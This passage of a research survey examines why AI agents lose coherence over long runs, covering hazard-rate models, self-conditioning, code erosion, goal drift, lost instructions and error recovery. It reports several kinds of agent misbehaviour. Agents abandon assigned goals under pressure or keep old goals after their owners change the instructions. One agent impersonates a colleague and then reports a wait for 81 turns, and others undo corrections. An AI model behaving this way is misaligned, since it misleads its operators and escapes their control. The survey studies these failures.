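| 100 | 37% | about 0% | 18% | 0.002% |

As with the easy and hard shops earlier, the fiddly jobs soon fail, and the combined curve flattens into the slow decline of the simple ones, even though both kinds of job follow the geometric law exactly. An analyst who saw only the 51% success rate at ten steps would infer a per-step reliability of 0.934 and forecast 3% success at fifty steps, when the true figure is 30%.

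The same effect can reproduce Mittal's projection. Imagine that 24% of the combinations practically never fail, 28% have a reliability of 0.945, and the remaining 48% have a reliability of 0.22. These invented numbers average 0.61, as required:

| Steps | Mittal's projection | Invented mix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

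With four adjustable numbers and only six figures to match, a good fit is not very surprising. The fit shows that averaging over unequal combinations is enough to explain the projection, but not that Mittal did this. The article gives only the average reliability, but Mittal has released the raw data, so anyone could check.

If the explanation is right, the 24% figure at 100 steps means that about a quarter of the combinations would succeed nearly every time and the rest almost never. It is not the chance that a typical agent finishes a typical job. A company choosing an agent for a particular job would want to know which group its combination was in, and the average doesn't show that. Mittal also labels the projections with the names of well-known benchmarks, but the projections use only the approximate number of steps in those benchmarks and don't estimate how the models would score on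 them.

### Does the hazard fall, or do the hard tasks drop out?

Nine months after proposing the half-life, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, *k*, to the exponential:

S(*t*) = 0.5^((*t* / T₅₀)^*k*).

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls over time if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, with most around 0.6, and people had a *k* of about 0.37. Adding an adjustable number to a curve never makes its best fit worse, but Ord was persuaded because *k* was below 1 for every model.

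A falling hazard makes very long tasks less hopeless. At ten times the 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 0.1%, whereas a *k* of 0.6 gives 6%. But high reliability becomes harder to reach, because more of the risk comes at the start. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours:

| Success rate required | Horizon, constant hazard | Horizon, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 73 minutes |
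| 90% | 73 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

Even these figures depend on the choice of curve. According to Ord, METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but it gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Most of the data come from the middle of the range, where the two curves nearly coincide, so they can't show which curve is right at the ends.

The falling hazard may also be an illusion caused by differences in difficulty among METR's tasks. The tea-shop table shows how a mixture of constant hazards produces a flattening curve. Ord himself made this point in a 2025 footnote. Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to try to find out what happens within a task.

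If every minute of a task carries the same risk of failure, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, succeeding twice at the shorter one is easier, because the second attempt starts again from the low-risk beginning. Comparing the rate of double successes with the single-run success rate on tasks twice as long should therefore show whether the risk rises or falls during a task, even when tasks differ in difficulty.

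For the strongest models in METR's two data releases, succeeding twice at a task was typically about as hard as succeeding once at a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. If the hazard (the chance of failure per unit of task length, given success so far) were constant, the second task would have to be twice as long, so these results suggest that the hazard rises. In the main analyses, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard.

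The evidence for a rise is weaker than those factors suggest. When Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, to avoid shared technical faults, the rise was statistically clear for all five of the strongest models in the first release but for only three of five in the second. When the analysis of the second release used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of its ten strongest models showed a statistically clear rise. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that lasts longer. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as hard from the start, the same pattern would appear even if the agent didn't get worse as it worked. Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several lengths to separate the two explanations.

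Ord's revision is probably right about how success varies across METR's tasks, but it is poor evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works.

### Early failures and late warnings

Logs of individual runs show more directly when agents fail, and many show trouble early. In Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow experiment, 6.2% of agents ate the sweet at the first of twenty steps. Over the other nineteen, agents that had not yet eaten it had an average chance of about 0.7% per step of doing so. Some of this drop occurred because the agents most prone to giving in tended to do so early, leaving the more resistant ones. The experiment mixed eight models and many invented personalities, and the odds of giving in were several times as high for agents told to behave like children as for those playing adults.

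The shape of the hazard also differed between models. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had one peak in failures early and another late. Fitting one *k* to all agents would hide these differences. The late peaks are a concern for anyone planning longer runs, because a test that stopped halfway would have missed them.

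In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues cite two studies of programming agents to argue that the simple model fails. In one of these, *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for moments when an agent notices a conflict in its own reasoning and carries on without resolving it. In one run, the agent had to work out which variables influence which, and its instructions said that nothing influences a variable called U. Its analysis showed two variables influencing U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the instructions, reversed the two arrows in its diagram and moved on without asking why the analysis had produced a different result, and the run failed.

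A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge found such moments in 16 of 44 runs by a Qwen model. Of those 16 runs, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. With a Gemma model, 75% of runs with such moments failed, compared with 55% of runs without them, a smaller difference that could easily be chance. Counting words such as "but" and "however" separated successes from failures about as well as the judge did.

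Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the error process is not memoryless, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Hard tasks produce more conflicts and more failures, so conflicts and failures would be correlated even if the risk of failure within each task were the same at every step. In the failed Qwen runs that had a warning, the first warning typically came 84% of the way through, with about nine reasoning steps left. The decisive mistake may already have happened by then, in which case the warning is a symptom of failure rather than a sign that the risk is about to rise.

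The other study, *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined where programming agents go wrong. It analysed 16,758 runs and looked closely at 914 failures in which the agent had edited the right part of the program but submitted a wrong solution. In 39.7% of these, the agent had lost its own progress. Usually it had edited the right file at least three times, but none of the attempts survived. In 97 cases it had written something close to the correct fix and later spoiled it, and in five of these the earlier version was identical to the official solution.

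This kind of failure made up 63.7% of the longest quarter of runs in the 914-case sample and 21.7% of the shortest. The difference may not mean that the hazard rises with length, because an agent that keeps rewriting the same file makes its own run longer, and a short run has little room for three failed edits. Near-correct fixes that agents later spoiled made up 10–11% of every quarter. That share might be expected to grow with length if longer runs gave agents more chances to ruin good work.

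Chen and colleagues say that *Coherence Collapse* shows failures clustering at one stage of a run. That stage is a kind of work, editing as opposed to searching and reading, rather than a point in time. The stage with the most failures also depends on the test. On a collection of problems in several programming languages, failures to find the right files or functions were more common than bad edits. Kim and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that every step has the same *r*, since some kinds of step are riskier than others, but their results are weaker evidence on whether an agent's thousandth edit is riskier than its tenth.

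The survey also contrasts steady compounding with the all-or-nothing results of Vending-Bench, where runs either made money or derailed. But a constant hazard also produces all-or-nothing results. If each run has a 2% risk of permanent breakdown per day, about 55% of runs will be intact after a month and the other 45% will have derailed. Evidence against a constant hazard would have to come from the timing of the breakdowns.

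*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) challenges the idea of a steady decline more directly. In its experiments, agents went abruptly from reliable success to collapse as they had to track more information and as the parts of that information became more dependent on one another. The point of collapse varied between models, and the agent's picture of the world generally went wrong before its actions became invalid. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* likewise found that agents' breaking points vary too much between kinds of work to be easily summarized by a single number.

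Such a threshold need not depend on the number of steps. An agent that repeats a simple job forever may never reach it. But a tea shop accumulates products, suppliers and promises, so an agent running one could be safe for a month and then cross the threshold as the business grows. Its hazard would rise because the job had changed, even though a fresh copy of the agent would still do the first day's job as well as before.

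### From hours to weeks

The shape of the hazard matters little within the range that evaluators have tested but a great deal beyond it. Suppose an agent stays coherent in 90% of eight-hour runs. The table extends that result with three Weibull curves that all agree at eight hours.

| Length of run | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) | Constant hazard | Rising hazard (*k* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 90% | 90% | 90% |
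| 1 day | 82% | 73% | 58% |
| 3 days | 67% | 39% | 6% |
| 2 weeks | 37% | 1% | less than one in a trillion |

None of the three is a forecast, and the rising curve leaves out any chance of recovery. But of two agents with the same eight-hour score, one may often last two weeks and the other may never do so. The hazard late in a run, among agents that have not yet failed, therefore matters most. If it levels off at a low value, early failures are a poor guide to the third week, and an operator could discard the runs that go wrong on the first day and keep the rest. If it rises, an operator would be wrong to feel reassured by a good first day.

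The reason the hazard falls also affects how much risk an agent faces when its owner moves it to a new shop. If the hazard falls only because agents in hard shops fail first, an agent's two weeks of survival mainly show that its shop is easy, and it would face the full initial risk in the new one. If the agent becomes safer as it gathers notes and experience, it might keep some of that safety in the new shop.

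More eight-hour runs would give a more precise estimate of the 90% and show whether failures come early or late within that time. But they could not show the effect of a context window that first overflows on the second day or a supplier who raises prices in the second week. Even 20 three-day runs would help distinguish a falling hazard from a constant or rising one. About 13 should survive if the hazard falls as in the table, 8 if it is constant, and 1 if it rises.

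## Is the decline caused by longer context, earlier mistakes or drifting goals?

By its third week, the tea-shop agent has more text to read than on its first day, more of its own mistakes in that text, and more unfinished work in its files. More time has also passed since anyone told it what the shop is for. Any of these could make it more likely to go wrong. In ordinary runs all four increase together, so separating them takes an experiment that changes one and holds the others fixed. Such an experiment is possible because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read and the persistence of information between steps can vary independently. For example, a harness can run a very long task in a small context window by summarizing as it goes.

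### Longer context

Mittal gave agents the same sequences of operations from the account-balance, variable-tracking and string-editing tasks in three ways. In the full-history version, agents received instructions one at a time and could see everything earlier. The shortened version had the same number of turns, but agents saw only a carried-over state and recent history. In the single-prompt version, agents received all the instructions at once.

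Mittal measured the decline in the logarithm of the odds of success, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and *p* is the probability of success. A slope of −0.44 means that each doubling of the number of steps multiplies the odds by e^(−0.44), or 0.64. The last column of the table applies each slope to a hypothetical agent that succeeds 80% of the time at 2 steps.

| What the agent sees | Slope per doubling | Odds multiplied by | Success at 32 steps |
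|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | −0.44 | 0.64 | 41% |
| Shortened history | −0.69 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Everything in one prompt | −0.40 | 0.67 | 45% |

In the experiment, the single-prompt version started from a lower success rate, and the full history gave the best results at every length. The difference between the shortened and full histories is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.000003), but the difference between the single prompt and the full history could easily be (*p* = 0.51).

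Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline. The single-prompt result supports part of this, since success fell at a similar rate without any back-and-forth. But a prompt with 32 instructions is also longer than one with two, so the number of steps and the length of the context still increased together.

Only the shortened version kept the text short, and it also took information away. If a wrong balance gets into the carried-over state, the instructions that would expose the error may no longer be visible. Long text could therefore do some harm while missing text does more. The result is a good argument against cutting an agent's history carelessly, but a weak one against context length as a cause, especially as 32 short instructions fill very little of a modern context window. (In the first Vending-Bench, by contrast, GPT-4o mini did worse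 with a larger window.)

A cleaner test keeps the whole history and makes sure it contains no mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall of facts from training.

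All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, were nearly perfect. A hundred turns of correct history therefore did almost no harm to large models of 2025, though agents now work through histories many times longer.

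### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues then put wrong answers among the models' earlier replies. The more they added, the less accurate a model was at turn 100. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, also appeared in the three large models, even though those models could handle a correct history of the same length.

The fall in accuracy per step that Mittal found could come from a single early error that the agent carried forward. Sinha and colleagues instead judged each update separately, so a fall in their score means that the model is making new mistakes. For example, if the total should be 50 but the model has 40, and the next word is worth 5, then 45 counts as a correct update.

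Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with errors. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples to imitate. They also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests of household tasks, online shopping and questions that require tools.

However, the Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh, and its written reasoning didn't refer to its earlier answers. Removing earlier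 turns from the history also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning in this simple form is probably a smaller problem than it was. But ignoring earlier answers works better for adding numbers than for running a shop, because the tea-shop agent has to build on what it promised customers and agreed with suppliers, and some of that will be wrong.

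Self-conditioning also can't explain an agent's first mistake, because until then the agent has no mistakes to imitate. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step until its first one, and a 5% chance at each step after that. The first mistake comes at step 100 on average, just as it would without self-conditioning, but over 1,000 steps the agent makes about 46 mistakes instead of 10. Self-conditioning could still bring on serious incoherence sooner if several harmless mistakes make a damaging one more likely.

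### Mistakes that stay in the work

Clearing the conversation removes an agent's mistakes from its context window but leaves them in its files. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by having programming agents repeatedly extend their own code, with a new conversation each time and only the folder of files carried over. The benchmark has 196 stages across 36 problems. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python code, and later has to add other languages, more flexible patterns and automatic fixes. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the program at the first stage has a lot to rewrite at the second.

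None of the 15 models tested got through every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. That figure understates how often it succeeded at new work, because the tests from earlier stages still applied and one old mistake could make every later stage fail. Counting only the tests for the current stage, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. Across the models, the pass rate on core tests, which cover what the instructions explicitly ask for, fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. On a broader set of hidden tests, it fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%.

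Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. They call one of their measures erosion, meaning that a program's logic piles up in a few tangled functions. They give each function *f* a mass,

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*),

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. If a program has one function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines (mass 160) and ten functions with a CC of 4 and 16 lines each (total mass 160), its erosion is 0.5.

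Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote out nearly identical code for each of seven options.

It is natural to suppose that tangled code caused the later failures, but the experiment gives little support for this. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models extra instructions to avoid bloated and over-engineered code:

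| Model | Erosion, basic instructions | Erosion, extra instructions | All tests passed, basic | All tests passed, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The code became much cleaner, but no model passed more stages. The extra instructions may have distracted the agents from correctness, which would hide a benefit of cleaner code. Later stages may also be harder in themselves. An evaluator could test this by starting an agent on the last stage with well-designed code that passes all the earlier tests. Orlanski and colleagues chose not to replace the agents' code because they wanted to see the effects of the agents' own decisions.

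They also compared the agents with 473 human software projects, in which erosion averaged 0.34, half the agents' 0.68. The agents' erosion also grew about five times as fast, but this result is less convincing because it compares the agents' average growth per stage with the human median per sampled change. A stage always adds a substantial feature, whereas a human change may be only a few lines.

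Several newer benchmarks also make agents build on their own work, and scores are low. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested nine leading models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 programming jobs, each worth several hours of work, and the best model solved 18.5%. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a test by the software company Replit in which agents build 17 web products through 241 successive requests. The strongest models pass up to 98% of the test plans but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of attempts.

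Agents can get low scores of this kind without getting worse as they go. An agent with a constant 84.5% chance of success on each job would complete about 18.5% of ten-job chains. The web products have an average of 32 test plans each. If a product had a 98% chance of passing each plan, it would have a 52% chance of passing all 32, so independent, evenly spread faults would produce a gap like the one Catasta reports. The figures are also changing quickly. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working products rose from 3% to 53%.

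A stronger test compares the same job inside and outside a long project. OpenHands' *EvoClaw*, a report on a benchmark of continuous software development, reports that scores on isolated tasks overestimate how agents perform once their earlier choices affect later work. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) compares agents' performance inside and outside 32 everyday projects that require them to coordinate work across 70 simulated web applications. Some projects take thousands of steps, and later parts depend on decisions, figures and documents from earlier ones. Agents did substantially worse on a sample of subtasks inside the projects than on the same subtasks alone, under the same scoring rules.

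No agent finished a whole project, but this is less informative than the comparison because even the best model completed only 38.5% of subtasks with a full harness and 31.5% with a minimal one. If each project had just five subtasks and success on each were independent, we would expect that model with the full harness to finish about 0.3 of the 32 projects.

The comparison is some of the best evidence that the run itself lowers recent models' performance, since the subtask and the marking stay the same. But it doesn't identify the cause, because an agent inside a project has a longer history, may have forgotten something, and may be working from a wrong figure it calculated earlier. Giving the agent correct figures and documents at the start of each subtask, without changing its history, would show how much of the loss comes from bad inputs. *DeliverBench* (2026) is a benchmark designed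 to follow such errors from one piece of professional work to the next.

### Drifting goals

An agent could also do competent work for the wrong purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* using a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each goal required buying different stocks, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. Emails and news stories then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. For example, a pension trustee might write that the fund's environmental policy was hurting pensioners.

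They scored drift by comparing these runs with runs that had no pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in a normal run and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measures inaction, which here means failing to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected drift. When the prompt only stated the goal of maximizing profits, the four models, all from 2024, had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions.

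Agents had more trouble changing course. In another version, they first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then return to the original goal. Most drifted more when the first phase was longer, and they were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 of these runs, some longer than 90,000 tokens.

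To test whether distance from the instructions caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that length alone has little effect. Drift rose when they filled the first phase with meaningless replies in the agent's name. They interpret this as agents copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies nonsense can't place a correct order, so some of the measured drift was a failure to use the tools at all.

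Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They scored the portfolio at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right stocks − wrong stocks) / total budget,

which is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. Unlike the earlier score, which adds up purchases over the whole run, this one returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

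Under pressure alone, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning models did better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning turned on, often recognized the right goal and still failed to follow it fully. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably recovered, and in the hardest version, where the goal also changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. So reasoning, which protected models in the adding task, only partly protected them in this more complicated one.

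It is debatable whether all of this is goal drift. In the hardest version, many agents invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, so they seem to have known the goal but not fully acted on it. Some may also have misread their instructions, since GPT-5-mini drifted only when the prompt didn't explicitly say that money already invested counted as part of the budget.

An agent can also get a high drift score because it objects to its goal on moral grounds. In a second simulation, agents in an emergency department were told to treat insured patients first, while critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent that started treating the sickest patients first would get a high drift score, though many people would want it to do that. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned goal, and most recovered after taking over from the older model.

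In another experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, after 15 steps without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Claude with reasoning usually switched to the new one, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. An agent can therefore persist with an old goal after its owner changes the instructions during a run, as well as drift from a goal it should keep.

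### Lost instructions

An agent may also break a rule because it no longer remembers it. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents follow a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages while doing routine office work. The best of thirty setups met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts. Each task had about 13 requirements, so an agent that met each one 92% of the time would get roughly the same result. One recurring failure was losing the details of rules over long runs. Other failures are harder to attribute to memory, such as letting a colleague's plausible request override the handbook, or carrying out a required check and then ignoring the result.

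Compaction could make such losses worse if the summary leaves out a rule. Harnesses commonly keep the system prompt outside the summary, so the instructions most at risk are those that arrive during the run, such as a note on day 6 from the tea shop's owner saying not to sell to a particular customer.

Details can also be lost when one agent briefs another. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a system in which a lead agent knows the exact names of the data fields a program must use, and writes a new description of the job for a programming agent. If the description paraphrases the names and leaves one out, the programming agent cannot recover it. A summary can omit a needed detail in the same way, though an agent that summarizes its own work may know better what it will need. Mittal's shortened histories are also close to compaction, but neither experiment isolates the loss of a standing instruction.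 To isolate it, an evaluator would give an agent a rule early in each run, compact the history in some runs but not in others, and then create an opportunity to break the rule.

Restoring lost instructions may help less than hoped. In *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026), agents took over software projects and had to work out the current requirements from a long history of conversations. They delivered everything asked for in 4.95% of cases, which rose only to 8.11% when the experimenters supplied the correct requirements. With six setups and 37 projects, those rates correspond to 11 and 18 successes out of 222. Nearly all the remaining failures occurred in agents that had been given the correct requirements, so forgotten requirements can't have caused them.

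### Consistent and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* splits error into bias and variance, which offers another way to compare these explanations. Suppose the tea shop needs 20 boxes of oolong. If the agent orders 26 in every run, the squared error is 36 and all of it is bias. If it orders 14 in half the runs and 26 in the other half, the average squared error is again 36, but all of it is variance.

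Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of error grows with longer reasoning, even after allowing for task difficulty. This counts against a steady drift towards one particular wrong goal as the main problem, since that would make runs go wrong in the same direction. It fits better with small accidents that send each run a different way. Self-conditioning would have that effect, because each run starts with different mistakes and then builds on them.

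But the split can't identify a cause on its own. Compaction can produce errors that look random if it removes a different instruction in each run, or consistent if it always removes the same one. Agents in the same shop also receive the same misleading emails, so they may fail together without sharing a goal. The split would be more useful if evaluators calculated it at several points during a run. A rising average error with little spread would suggest a common cause, such as a shared wrong belief, while a growing spread would suggest chance mistakes that accumulate.

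### Which explanations still hold

For current models, the best-supported cause of decline is damage that accumulates in an agent's work. It appears in 2026 models, and starting a new conversation doesn't remove it. The evidence for long context alone and for drift under pressure looks weaker, because good 2025 models largely withstood both. But those tests lasted a hundred turns or fewer, so they can't rule out either cause in a run of several weeks. The evidence for self-conditioning is between the two. Reasoning removed it from a simple task, but many reasoning models still followed another agent's bad example in a harder one.

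No experiment described here separates all these causes in the same long run. A simulated shop would make this possible, because an evaluator can copy it. On day 20, the evaluator could save the shop and continue from several copies, each with one change:

| Change on day 20 | Performance should improve if the cause is |
|---|---|
| Correct the mistakes in the history but keep its length | The agent imitating its own mistakes |
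| Replace the history with a short, accurate summary | Long context, or the agent imitating its own mistakes |
| Repair the shop's records and orders but keep the history | Damage accumulated in the work |
| Repeat the original instructions at the end of the history | Forgotten or neglected instructions |

If none of these changes helps, even in combination, the shop has probably become harder to run. If 40% of unchanged shops go seriously wrong in the following week, detecting a fall to 20% would take about 80 shops per version, by the usual standards of statistical power. Andon Labs reports $104 in fees for a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol. At that rate, running 80 shops for 20 days and then continuing each in five versions for a week would cost about $1,300.

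## Do agents recover after going wrong, and what keeps them coherent for longer?

The share of time an agent spends coherent depends as much on how quickly it recovers as on how rarely it fails, so builders can improve either. Most measurements of recovery come from runs of a few dozen to a few hundred steps, much shorter than a month in the tea shop, but they show where recovery tends to fail.

### Do agents notice their mistakes?

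Agents often fail to recover after going wrong. In 38.5% of the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the agent never detected its first mistake. Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Programming agents often missed their own errors but recovered anyway because the feedback exposed them. Agents operating a computer were more likely to notice that something was wrong, but without such feedback they stayed stuck.

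*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that feedback. Ten programming agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, developed 73 software features in 2 to 10 stages. Each stage extended the agent's own earlier code, and nobody told the agent whether it had passed the hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents could write their own tests, but these rarely covered earlier stages. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 22.6% of stages after a failure, compared with 70.2% after a success. Some of this gap is probably because a hard feature is hard at every stage, but 72.9% of the later stages that failed contained a defect carried over from an earlier stage.

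Agents often have access to evidence of their mistakes. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. In one log they describe, from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. These figures exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence, though, because the sample contains only failures. An agent that read the evidence and fixed the problem would usually have succeeded and so been left out.

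### Does knowing about an error lead to a repair?

If agents fail to recover mainly because they don't notice their errors, telling them about an error should help a lot. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this by saving 129 situations in which an agent had just made a real mistake, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Twelve models took over from these points with four levels of help. To recover completely, a model had to correct the error, leave other data intact, finish the task and, if there was a user, tell them what had happened.

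| Help given | Corrected, all models | Complete recovery, all models | Corrected, GPT-6.1 Sol | Complete recovery, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| "An earlier action was wrong" | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Which action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| A plan for repairing it | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Most of the twelve models carried on without repairing their mistake, even after learning exactly which action was wrong. Ten were open-weight, many of them small, so we can infer little about leading agents from the averages. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is much more recent, did far better than the rest.

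The low rates partly reflect the choice of errors. Fifteen were impossible to fix, and Dokme and colleagues could demonstrate a fix for only 57. For the fixable errors in the two environments where GPT-6.1 Sol ran, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. Many of the errors had also produced a success message, whereas the mistakes in Duan and colleagues' logs, such as typing into the wrong box, are often visible on the screen. That may be why agents recovered from 55% of those mistakes on desktop tasks.

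Agents in those logs usually fixed an error soon after recognising it or not at all. Of the desktop errors that agents recognised and corrected, they fixed 73% within two steps of recognising them, though the slowest recovery took 78 steps from the original mistake. Newer models recovered more often. On tasks where all three models tested made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%.

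Agents may later undo a repair. In one of the SecondChance environments, agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 84 runs and later undid the correction in 13 of them. When the harness made the correction, agents still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A month-long test therefore needs to check whether corrections last.

### The old plan or a new one

Some studies count an agent as recovered when it returns to a known good route. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared agents' paths through a website with the path a person had taken. An agent that chose one step at a time returned to the person's path after about 36% of its deviations, and one that wrote a full plan first returned after 31%. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents made partial progress, drifted off every valid path and failed to get back, often even though a search had already given them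 the tools they needed.

Returning to the original route is not always desirable. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) let agents explore a website and then revise their plans. The revised plans were less like human plans than the first ones, but the agents completed more of their subgoals.

The more serious problem is replanning without correcting the belief that caused the error. In 34 of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the agent responded to trouble, usually by replanning or trying again, but it never completely removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop returned in a different form. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) similarly found that when users revised a request partway through, even capable web agents often continued with assumptions from the old request.

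### Notes, summaries and fresh starts

The simplest aid to coherence is a task list and a progress file kept outside the context window. In one of Anthropic's early harnesses, one agent broke a specification into tasks, and a second built one feature at a time and left notes for the next session. Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working version of this in an evening, with a short script and one data file.

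Notes can also preserve mistakes. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with built-in agents, told its agents to rewrite their scratchpad frequently instead of adding to it. If the tea-shop agent only adds notes, "oolong out of stock" remains in the file after the delivery, and the agent may treat it as current in a later session.

Evidence on whether notes help is mixed. Khanal and colleagues' notepad did not help on longer tasks, but more notes were associated with higher earnings in YC-Bench. The value of notes may depend on whether they contain information the agent can no longer see.

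Compaction can lose details that turn out to matter, so the hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps the complete log outside the context window and lets the harness fetch any part of it again. Anthropic's and Cursor's accounts of these harnesses don't include results for the same agent with and without compaction. A fair test would compare compaction with dropping old text, or with a window large enough to hold the whole run. Mittal's shortened histories, which lowered success, are the closest substitute for such a test.

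Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it believed its context window was nearly full, a habit Anthropic's engineers call context anxiety. Compaction did not stop this, but starting a new agent with a written handover did. When the engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was gone and the restarts had become "dead weight". By contrast, Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's agents still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision. Both accounts are engineers' observations without published figures, and they concern different models and harnesses.

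### Rewinding the work as well as the conversation

Starting a new conversation doesn't undo the damage an agent has already done to its files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets agents return to an earlier point in their run. The harness restores both the conversation and the files from that point, and adds a note from the agent about what went wrong.

They tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. When an agent submitted its work, it learned only the first requirement it had not met, and a run ended if it failed the same one five times in a row. Removing one part of the method at a time gave these results for GPT-5.4:

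| What happens after a failure | Assignments completed | Average progress through the requirements |
|---|---|---|
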